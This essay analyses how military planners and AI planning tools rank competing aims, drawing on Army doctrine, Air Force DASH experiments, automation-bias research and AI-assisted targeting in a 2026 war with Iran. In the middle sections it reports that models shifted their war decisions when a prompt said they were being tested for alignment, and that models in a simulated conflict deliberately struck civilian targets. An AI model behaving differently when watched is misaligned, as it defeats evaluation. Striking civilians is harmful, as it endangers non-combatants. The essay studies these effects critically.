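Army staffs often rank plans instead of scoring them on a scale. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) describes a matrix in which the best plan on each criterion gets a 1, the next gets a 2, and so on. The staff multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight, and the plan with the lowest total wins. In the manual's sample, two plans compete on simplicity, manoeuvre, fires, civil control and mass, with double weight on manoeuvre and mass. The second plan wins with a total of 10, against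 11 for the first. If the weight on civil control were doubled, the plans would tie, and if it were tripled, the first plan would win.

Ranking the plans on each aim removes the scales because it keeps only the plans' order and discards the distances between them. Plan Z ranks second on evacuation whether it moves 6,500 people or 8,900. If the brigade's staff gave evacuation three times the weight of each other aim, Y and Z would tie on weighted ranks, but Y would come first on weighted scores.

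Staffs also get the weights wrong. An April 2016 revision of the manual corrected errors in its instructions for weighting criteria. Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, warned against making one weight so large that the others no longer affect the result. In his example, plan A is better on the most important criterion and plan B is better on the other three, which have weights of 3, 2 and 1. The lower total wins. If the top criterion has a weight of 5, B wins by 16 to 17. If it has a weight of 6, the plans tie at 18, and the staff will recommend A because it is better on the top criterion.

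Schropfer treats this as an error. It could also be what a commander wants, since a large enough weight turns a weighted sum into a strict order of priority. The staff should then state that order, because a reader of the table would otherwise assume the other criteria had influenced the result.

The manual tells planners to avoid drawing conclusions from the totals, which come from "a quantitative analysis of subjective weights," and says that comparing plans on each criterion is probably more useful. A commander cannot make that comparison if the software shows her only a ranked list.

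### Priorities in a model that states no weights

A language model that recommends one of the three plans has no table of weights for anyone to inspect. How it trades the aims against each other depends on its training, the wording of the prompt and the data it receives.

Training seems to push different models in the same direction. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared 23 frontier models with more than 1,200 people on ten scenarios that set values such as honesty, equity and autonomy against each other. In three of the ten, most model answers went against the human majority. Where the human and model majorities agreed, the majority value was chosen by 52 to 74 percent of people and in 87 to 99 percent of model answers. A headquarters that consults three models may therefore get less disagreement than it would from three staff officers.

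Asking a model what it values does not reliably show how it will rank those values when they conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then concrete conflicts between the same values. Their priorities shifted between the two settings, mostly in the same direction across models.

Varying the scenario and observing how the answer changes is more informative. In a conjoint experiment, a method borrowed from survey research, the researcher gives the model the same decision many times with different combinations of facts, then calculates how much each fact affects the answer. This is similar to the paired questions about the car wash, except that several facts change at once.

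In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to rate from 0 to 100 how ready it was to order an invasion. He set each of seven facts to high or low, which made 128 combinations in each of five scenarios, and ran each combination 100 times. High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Each harmful consequence lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths lowered it the least.

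That last result is weaker than it looks because the two scales covered different ranges. "Low" meant up to 5,000 deaths for civilians but up to 1,000 for the invader's own soldiers, while "high" meant at least 10,000 for both. Civilian deaths therefore roughly doubled from low to high, while military deaths rose about tenfold. As Parnell and Trainor would predict, even a model that valued both kinds of life equally should give civilian deaths less weight here, because their range was narrower.

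In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and labelled each of five facts only as "low" or "high". In half of the runs, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". With that sentence, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and the relative influence of the facts changed. The table gives each fact's effect in standard deviations of the models' answers and, in brackets, its share of the five effects combined.

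| Fact | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 (36%) | 0.79 (36%) |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 (26%) | 0.88 (41%) |
| Domestic support | 0.60 (19%) | 0.30 (14%) |
| Military victims | 0.33 (10%) | 0.12 (6%) |
| Economic cost | 0.29 (9%) | 0.08 (4%) |

The probability of success was the largest influence in 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims were the largest in 12 with it. Chupilkin attributes the change mainly to the falling influence of success and domestic support, because the rise for civilian victims was too small to distinguish from chance. The shares differ slightly from this account, since the share for success stays about the same while the share for civilian victims grows at the expense of the other three.

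On either reading, a sentence with no information about the war changed which consideration ranked first. A supplier's standing instructions to a planning model can be several pages long, and the commander may never see them. The experiment does not show how such instructions would affect a brigade's plan, because its questions to national leaders concerned a full-scale war and included no casualty figures.

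### Aims and facts left out

In a weighted sum, leaving an aim out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, recommends comparing plans by how far each one reduces the two to four greatest risks. The method always weights risks to the mission more heavily than risks to the force, but the size of the difference is "completely at the planner's discretion". Brender, a retired Army major, would avoid anything a staff cannot count, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve, because combat can affect it only indirectly.

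This makes planning faster, and it is reasonable when the countable risks are the ones that matter. But suppose a hurried staff lists only the airfield, as a risk to the mission, and the reserve, as a risk to the force. X leads Z by 0.2 on the airfield and trails by 0.2 on the reserve, so X wins under every weighting that Brender's rule allows. The ranking then leaves out the civilians, although nobody decided to put them last, and the table has no row that would show the commander the omission.

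Missing data can affect a language model similarly, though less predictably. The model may fill the gap from general knowledge or treat a village that no report mentions as empty. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and identifies degraded information as one of the main influences on their reliability. A planning tool should therefore distinguish "no civilians" from "no report on civilians" before it scores anything.

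### One crisis, three models

The choice of model can set a priority. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In every run, one model played all six nations for 14 turns, choosing three actions per nation per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

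Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks of the same kind. The values ran from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Measure | LLaMA 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
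| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Every model crossed what Drinkall calls a red line by deliberately attacking civilian targets, which is unlawful. The clearest difference in the rate of civilian strikes was between LLaMA and Gemini. GPT-4o's rate was not statistically distinguishable from either, although GPT-4o was less likely than LLaMA to make any civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in the number of dual-use strikes. Average expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike were 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

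Drinkall also tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Region made no significant difference to civilian strikes but some difference to dual-use strikes. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many dual-use strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and LLaMA chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. Most other regional comparisons showed no significant difference, but with ten runs per model in each region, the study could easily have missed a modest bias.

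Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. But each run allowed 252 choices, and random picks would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, so all three models avoided civilian targets considerably. The study has no human baseline, and its models are old by the standards of late 2026. Their ranking therefore matters less than Drinkall's broader conclusion that an army chooses a level of legal and moral risk when it chooses a model.

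Tests of legal knowledge might not reveal that choice. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations, and found critical gaps. But a model could know the law perfectly and still strike railway stations often, because the law permits some attacks on dual-use targets.

A headquarters could use the airfield plans to test how its own planning model ranks aims. Suppose two models both recommend Z. The staff lowers Z's evacuation score from 0.65 to 0.59, to represent slightly worse conditions, and runs both models again. A model that behaves as if it had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 will switch to X, which would evacuate 4,000 people and now leads by 0.670 to 0.667. A model that behaves as if it required a minimum evacuation score of 0.6 will switch to Y, which would evacuate 9,000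 people and is the only plan still above that minimum.

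## Tests of AI-generated plans and what they measure

Most published tests of planning software measure how fast it produces a plan and whether the plan would work. Both are easier to score than how the software ranks competing aims. The best-known tests are the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. In each one, programmers spend about two weeks writing tools, which battle managers try out in simulated combat. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, so they plan in minutes, whereas the 101st Airborne brigade needed 23 hours to produce an order.

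### The three rounds of 2025

The Air Force divides command into 52 choices, and each 2025 DASH round tested a single function. In DASH-1, the function was deciding which actions against a unit or object are permissible, possible and desirable, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. Four industry teams and one military team built the tools, and American and Canadian battle managers used them.

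The battle managers worked through a combat scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, according to the Air Force, the machines made errors about as often as people did. Because the run without AI always came first, some of the gain may come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold difference, but the organisers could have tested for it by reversing the order for half the participants.

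Only the word "desirable" in this task involves priorities. Destroying an enemy radar may be lawful and possible, but undesirable if the commander would rather keep listening to its signals. The published results give only a single count of valid solutions, so they do not show how well the tools handled such cases.

DASH-2, held in July 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Six companies and a team of Air Force engineers took part. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the AI tools were 400 times faster, at 0.8 seconds per plan against 320. By the same figures, they were 120 times faster at delivering a complete set of plans.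 Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*.

Claude also said that some of the machine plans were not completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and an officer needs more expertise to catch subtle errors than absurd ones. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, gives a more positive official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true if the human staff made as many mistakes as the software, but neither Claude nor Henley gave the human error rate. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that a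 single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer in the middle of a battle would have time to read only the options at the top of the list. Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations "based on the commander's intent and the evolving situation", but the results cover only speed, quantity and errors, not whether a commander would have ranked the options the same way.

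A longer list can still help a commander act on her priorities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager at DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. The experiment led him to consider a satellite instead, which would keep the aircraft out of danger.

DASH-3 followed in September, with six companies, one military team, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The task was now to produce whole courses of action, for example to strike a target, move aircraft from a damaged base, or protect a disabled Navy vessel. The best tool produced plans in under a minute, and the Air Force judged 97 percent of them viable and tactically valid. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the human planners took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans met the same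 standard. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output.

Ohlund qualified the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written documents for its software. The human participants had mostly trained for air operations, but the problems also involved space, naval and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Unlike the computer, they forgot or misremembered what they had read.

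The 48 percent is therefore weak evidence of how an experienced staff would perform on familiar work. It may be a reasonable estimate for officers who face an unfamiliar problem under pressure, which will happen often in a war. But a headquarters should not expect 97 percent from its own software unless somebody has prepared the data equally well. Richards and Arrington make the same point about data preparation and add that a two-week sprint is far from a full deployment.

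The comparison also sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. Suppose seven tools each had a true success rate of 80 percent and the Air Force scored 30 plans from each. The highest score would be about 90 percent by luck alone. Such luck cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but it probably inflates the 97 percent somewhat. Henley's account omits the number of plans, the scoring criteria and the other tools' results.

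The simulation did not fully include weather, which is another reason for caution. The organisers announced its effects manually, for example by closing an airfield, so the tools may have had fewer chances to make the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH-2. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

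### The rounds of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the functions from the three earlier rounds in an experiment called MASH, with Space Force personnel among the operators. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes how one tool recommended actions against a target, another ranked the capabilities best suited to each action, and a third added the supporting forces. Tools from different companies worked together in this sequence. The choice of actions is especially important in this arrangement, because if the first tool leaves out continued observation of the target, the other two will never plan for it.

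Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund said early trends resembled the previous results but analysis was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Neither account includes a validity figure.

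In another DASH round in July, teams again built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, from the U.S. Air Force. This time the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fire, changed during the scenario. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must "weigh trade-offs, and make decisions when there is no perfect answer". Making such decisions is much closer to setting priorities than matching weapons to targets is, but Henley reports no results on speed, validity or the trade-offs people chose.

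### When officers chose to use a model

The DASH organisers presented participants with the tools, whereas officers at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College could decide for themselves when a language model was worth using. The college ran five planning exercises in 2024–2025 and gave a small number of students access to a language model in four of them. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a faculty member and a graduate of the college, reports that students used the model mostly at the start of planning, especially in mission analysis, and much less when they developed and compared plans.

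Students also used the model more outside their own field. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when he was assigned to plan logistics or information in an exercise. In the last and largest exercise, more students worked in their own specialities, and those who consulted the model often found that its answers repeated what they already knew. Students usually asked colleagues instead when they could. Many began with enthusiasm and became frustrated because they did not know how to get useful answers.

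This pattern is a reasonable way to learn an unfamiliar subject, but it carries a risk for priorities. Staffs settle the criteria for judging plans during mission analysis, so the students relied on the model most while the aims were still being decided. They also relied on it most in fields where they were least able to notice a mistake.

The evidence comes from student surveys and the vendor's usage records, which can show when people opened the tool but not whether it improved their plans. The few who kept using it in later steps said its answers were better in those steps, but Chapa and Cantu acknowledge that they may have been the students who had persisted long enough to get good at it. The college did not judge the trial by the quality of the plans, so the results don't show whether the students were right to stop using the model.

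They recommend that planning teams check their own analysis against the model's at fixed points, including the comparison of courses of action. This would give more people practice with the tool. It would also bring the model into the step where a staff weighs one aim against another, so a college that adopts the idea should record whether the students' rankings change and why.

An experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College came closer to testing quality. It compared mission analysis by a traditional student staff with an AI-assisted version that used agents built on a Palantir platform. A 2026 Small Wars Journal article on the experiment reports that the AI-assisted version was clearly more efficient and produced good written products but still needed human oversight.

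### The 36 percent claim

The most widely advertised result for Thunderforge, the planning tool at the Pacific and European commands, is that planning became 36 percent faster. Scale AI, the main contractor, uses the figure to promote an e-book and applies it to "strategic and operational planning time". *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of a Breaking Defense item about the e-book, reports that independent testing found planning teams completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality.

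The claim about mission analysis is much narrower. If mission analysis takes three hours of a ten-hour planning cycle, cutting it by 36 percent saves about 65 minutes, or 11 percent of the cycle. The summary does not say that the teams in the test used Thunderforge or worked at either command. It attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it.

A comparison with control groups could be better evidence than a DASH run in which everyone practised without AI first. But the public accounts are all based on the vendor's promotional material, and no original report of the test seems to be available. Without one, outsiders cannot check how many teams took part, who judged their work, or whether the judges knew which teams had used AI.

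### What a viable plan leaves open

By Richards and Arrington's explanation, a plan is "viable and tactically valid" essentially if it could work within constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Ohlund said the DASH-3 tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, the combination of forces and the route. A plan can meet all of these criteria and still serve the wrong aim.

Suppose a headquarters has one tanker aircraft to refuel its fighters and bombers. It can use the tanker to refuel aircraft protecting a drifting ship or aircraft attacking missile launchers that threaten an airfield.

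| | Protect the ship | Attack the launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Aircraft and weapons | Available | Available |
| Arrival | In time | In time |
| Route | Avoids known air defences | Avoids known air defences |
| Chance that the ship survives | 90% | 40% |
| Chance that the airfield stays open | 50% | 95% |

Because both plans are viable, a tool would score 100 percent whether it always recommended protecting the ship or always recommended attacking the launchers. The score would be the same even if the commander had said that losing the airfield would end the campaign. Ohlund's list includes risk, but a program can estimate a 60 percent chance of losing the ship without any information about whether that risk is acceptable.

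The DASH-3 evaluators may have given some weight to the commander's intent. Henley says that a battle course of action should align with that intent, and a strict evaluator might have rejected a plan that ignored it. But people and software received the intent before the experiment, in the 20 pages they were given. At most, then, the 97 percent figure shows that a tool can follow priorities somebody has already set.

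This is still good evidence for letting software do more of the search for feasible plans. If a staff produces three plans, as in DASH-2, and only 48 percent are viable, as in DASH-3, the commander has on average between one and two plans that would work. She then has little choice about priorities, because fuel and timing limits have ruled out most of the alternatives. Ten sound plans would let her see how much worse off the airfield would be if she protected the ship, and the time saved would let her weigh that tradeoff. People who want human commanders to set priorities therefore have a reason to welcome these tools.

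But the Air Force expects to give software more than feasibility checks. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a more advanced arrangement in which the computer does the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" and a person makes some final decisions. Triage and sequencing may be routine when the commander has given clear rules. However, the published DASH results do not support letting software decide between the ship and the airfield, because they do not report how well any tool made such a choice.

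### An experiment on priorities

A test of priority setting would have to keep feasibility constant. Organisers could write eight scenarios, each with six plans that independent experts have found viable and Pareto optimal, so that a commander can prefer one plan to another only by ranking the aims. The commander's written guidance would determine which aim takes priority in four scenarios and leave two important aims unranked in the other four.

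For the scenarios with clear guidance, each commander would privately rank the six plans. The software and an officer who has worked with her would then try to predict her ranking from the guidance. Six plans make 15 pairs, so a simple score is the number of pairs the prediction puts in the same order as she did, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by 15. If the software gets 12 pairs right and 3 wrong, it scores 0.6. The commander should also rank the plans again a month later, with the place names changed. If she puts only 13 pairs in the same order as before, she scores 0.73, and nobody should expect the software to do much better.

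When the commander's guidance doesn't rank her aims, a planning system should ask her which takes priority. Testers would count how often it asks and how often it picks an aim without telling her. A system that asked about everything would score perfectly, so testers would also need to count unnecessary questions in scenarios where the guidance is clear. Human staffs should take the same test, since they may also fill gaps in the guidance without telling anyone.

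It is harder to test whether software could set priorities well by itself, because such a test has no answer key. Commanders and models could each choose a plan and give reasons, and judges could assess the choices without knowing whether a person or a model made them. The judges should include senior officers, lawyers, elected officials and people who live near military bases. The organisers should report each group's verdict separately, because a single average would require them to decide how much weight to give each group.

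DASH already has the operators, the simulations and scenarios with changing rules, so the Air Force could add such a test fairly cheaply. The Air Force should randomise who works with AI first and publish the results for every tool. If a model predicted the commander's rankings as well as her own staff did, and prompted her for a decision when her guidance didn't cover a case, a headquarters would have good reason to let it draft routine rankings for her approval. If the judges also preferred the model's choices where the aims were unranked, it would be hard to argue that commanders choose better. The main reason to leave the choice to them would then be the need for a person who can be held accountable for the losses.

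## How recommendations and speed affect the person who decides

An officer is responsible for a plan in name only unless she has formed her own view of it. Planning software can keep her from forming that view, even if it leaves her authority intact, because it affects which plan she sees first, which plans she never sees and how long she has to think. But she may also reject a recommendation that was better than her own idea.

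### The first plan on the screen

Anchoring is the tendency for the first proposal a person sees to influence their later judgements. Suppose the brigade commander has to hold an airfield and evacuate a town, and her planning tool first shows her plan X, which holds the airfield firmly and moves 4,000 people. She thinks that is too few, so her staff finds trucks for another 1,000 and she approves the plan. If the tool had first shown her plan Y, which moves 9,000 people but holds the airfield weakly, she might have evacuated 1,000 fewer people to hold it more firmly. Both corrections are sensible, but she evacuates 5,000 people in one case and 8,000 in the other only because a different plan appeared first.

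Wilcox and Metcalf describe a wargame played at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 by officers on a course for theatre army staffs. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the AI-assisted team from using its language model at first. As soon as the rules allowed, the players asked the model for solutions. Its plan looked valid but ignored the limits on their resources, and the team built on it. The players noticed the problem about thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

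The team's half hour of thinking within the flawed plan is ordinary anchoring, since a confident colonel with a bad plan might have had the same effect. To find out whether the machine made the anchoring worse, an experimenter would have to give the same plan to a second team and say that a respected officer wrote it. The player's remark is better evidence of a problem specific to machines, though it is only one remark by one player, because the player still cited the output as a reason to carry on after the team had found the flaw.

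The players at least found the mistake, because a plan that needs more ships or fuel than the force has will eventually fail in play. A plan that put the wrong aim first might have run smoothly to the end of the game, giving nobody a reason to recheck it.

### When trust exceeds accuracy

Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine's output, into errors of commission and errors of omission. A commander makes an error of commission if she takes a road because the tool marks it as safe, even though a patrol has reported mines there. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't check for a school beside the road because the tool gives no warning of one. Omission is probably the greater danger in setting priorities, because when an aim is missing from the screen, nobody has anything to disagree with. The students who left Taiwan out of their policy proposals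 had the same difficulty.

Better software can make the bias stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an officer reviews 100 recommendations from a tool that is right 90 times. She stays alert and catches six of the ten mistakes, so four get through. Her next tool is right 98 times out of 100. After weeks with almost no problems, she catches only one mistake in ten, so on average 1.8 of the two mistakes get through.

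The army is right to buy the second tool, since fewer mistakes reach the troops. But the officer's review used to stop 30 mistakes in every 500 recommendations and now stops one. Although her signature looks the same as before, anyone who relies on it as a safeguard is now relying almost entirely on the tool.

This example assumes that somebody can count the mistakes. An officer may come to trust a tool because it has recognised tanks correctly for a month, and then also trust its ranking of aims, where it has no comparable record because nobody can count how often it puts the right aim first.

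### Options never shown and time never given

An unbiased commander can still lose control of the choice. Some tools in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment generated hundreds of solutions per problem, and a screen may have room for five. If the brigade's tool sorts its plans with a weight of 0.6 on the airfield, all five may be versions of X. The commander can study them carefully and reject them all, but she cannot choose Z because she doesn't know it exists. Training her to be more sceptical would help little, since the five plans may be as good as their scores indicate.

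Rejecting all five also takes time, and time pressure makes whatever is already on the screen more attractive. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional example of this pressure. An AI system tells a lieutenant colonel, with 98.7 percent confidence, that hostile drones are approaching over the Baltics, and recommends that she authorise lethal fire. Jamming blocks her call to the troops on the ground. A second system reports a larger swarm heading for Romanian airbases, and a third, without being asked, fills her screen with drafted strike orders and reassigned air defences. A timer gives her 60 seconds, and a synthetic voice says that delay increases the risk to NATO forces by 42 percent per minute.

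The scene is invented and is not evidence about real systems, but the 42 percent is a well-chosen detail. It gives the officer a number for the risk of waiting, but she has none for the chance that firing starts a war. With a minute left, she has to weigh a precise figure against a feeling that something is wrong. Whoever chose to calculate only the first risk has already largely ranked the two for her.

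Some short deadlines are genuine. If the drones are real, an officer who takes ten minutes to think carefully may lose an airbase. A commander may do better to decide beforehand which threats justify immediate fire, but this works only for situations someone foresaw. In the scene, the officer suspects that the enemy is baiting NATO into shooting first, and a rule written for ordinary attacks would not cover that.

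### Rejecting sound advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's recommendation in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable. It can be deadly, as when the crew of the Vincennes overrode a correct identification and shot down an airliner. Kahn and colleagues suggest that algorithm aversion gets less attention than automation bias partly because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A commander who loses a convoy after ignoring good advice may face fewer questions than one who loses it after following bad advice.

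How far an officer should defer to an algorithm depends on how accurate each of them is. Suppose she identifies aircraft correctly 77 percent of the time, the algorithm does so 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases with only two possible answers, they will disagree about 28 times. The algorithm will be right in about 21 of those disagreements and the officer in about 8 (figures are rounded). If she always trusts herself, she gives up 21 correct answers to keep 8. But if the algorithm is right only half the time, she will be right in more than three-quarters of their disagreements and should ignore it.

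Psychologists call trust in a tool well calibrated when it matches the tool's accuracy. An officer can rarely work out for herself how much to trust a tool, because she has seldom seen enough of its results to know how accurate it is and has to rely on what others tell her.

### The experiment at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran what they describe as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited through a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or younger and with some university education, from a 2022 survey that gave the same task to people in nine countries.

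Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

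The main analysis covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because in the harder rounds participants could not always check the answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues counted changing an answer to match wrong advice as automation bias, and failing to switch to correct advice as algorithm aversion.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
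| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the third row allow for differences in practice scores, age, sex, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. Wrong advice was less than half as likely to mislead the cadets as the public, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public) do not overlap. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that young officers will follow AI advice without question.

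Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This conclusion looks doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 easier rounds should have included AI advice. The researchers counted 516, apparently nearly all of them. The advice should have been correct in about half of these, or 258, and the researchers counted 229 of those (89 percent) as aversion.

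People who scored 77 percent in practice are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count seems to include cadets who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how common algorithm aversion is, or whether cadets are more prone to it than other people.

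The researchers call the cadets better calibrated partly because the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person hardly affected the cadets. The description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, because the researchers had made the advice right about half the time in both cases, but the cadets responded reasonably given that they had nothing else to go on. An army whose officers respond this way depends heavily on whoever is allowed to describe a product as extensively tested.

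The cadets' military training may explain why they did better, but Kahn and colleagues say their study cannot establish this. They also stress the cadets' education in AI as an explanation, yet a participant's background in AI did not significantly predict whether wrong advice would mislead them. Another possibility is that members of the public were guessing, which would give them good reason to take advice from anyone. They scored 52 percent in practice, close to chance on a choice between two answers. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

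The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the machine had failed to flag. The cadets were in their early twenties and faced no danger. A tired lieutenant colonel in the third week of a war may rely on the machine more or less than they did.

The task had a correct answer, which limits how far the result applies to priorities. An aircraft is friendly or hostile whatever anyone thinks, so researchers can count mistakes. When a commander moves from plan Z to plan X after seeing the tool's recommendation, they can't count the change as an error, because she may have learned something about the airfield or may have deferred to the tool.

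Researchers could test whether a commander's choice depends on things that should not matter. Suppose 100 commanders see plan X at the top of the screen and another 100 see plan Y there, with the same information about every plan. If 60 in the first group choose X but only 35 in the second do, the order of the list accounts for the choice of about 25 commanders in every 100. Those commanders would have approved a priority that was determined by the sorting rule, though the test would not show which plan was better.

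### Speed and scale in the Iran campaign

The war with Iran put officers under this kind of pressure on a much larger scale. Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first twenty-four hours and more than 13,000 within thirty-eight days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and roughly one every four minutes over the thirty-eight days.

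These intervals don't show how long anyone had to decide, because staffs prepare many strikes long before a war and several officers can review targets at once. At ten minutes each, reviewing the first day's 1,000 targets would take one officer about 167 hours, or 14 officers one twelve-hour shift. A large headquarters can manage that, so the totals alone do not prove that approval was a formality. But an officer who can read a target's file in ten minutes may need far longer to check that it is still accurate.

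The software reduced the number of people involved as well as the time. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. At that ratio, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much output. This saves a great deal of labour, but it also leaves far fewer people who might point out that a building looks odd.

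The Washington Institute reports that in Iran, Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, with Anthropic's Claude as an additional reasoning layer. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to find "top-priority targets" and help choose the weapons. That description fits two different arrangements. Commanders may have set the priority themselves, for example by deciding that missile launchers mattered most, and used Maven to find them. Or they may have worked down a list of thousands of candidates scored by Maven, in which case the scoring set much of the priority.

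The order of targets matters even if the force eventually strikes everything on the list. Analysts have three more weeks to update the file on a target that comes up on day 21 than on one that comes up in the first hour. The force attacks a high-ranked target sooner, which leaves less time to find a mistake.

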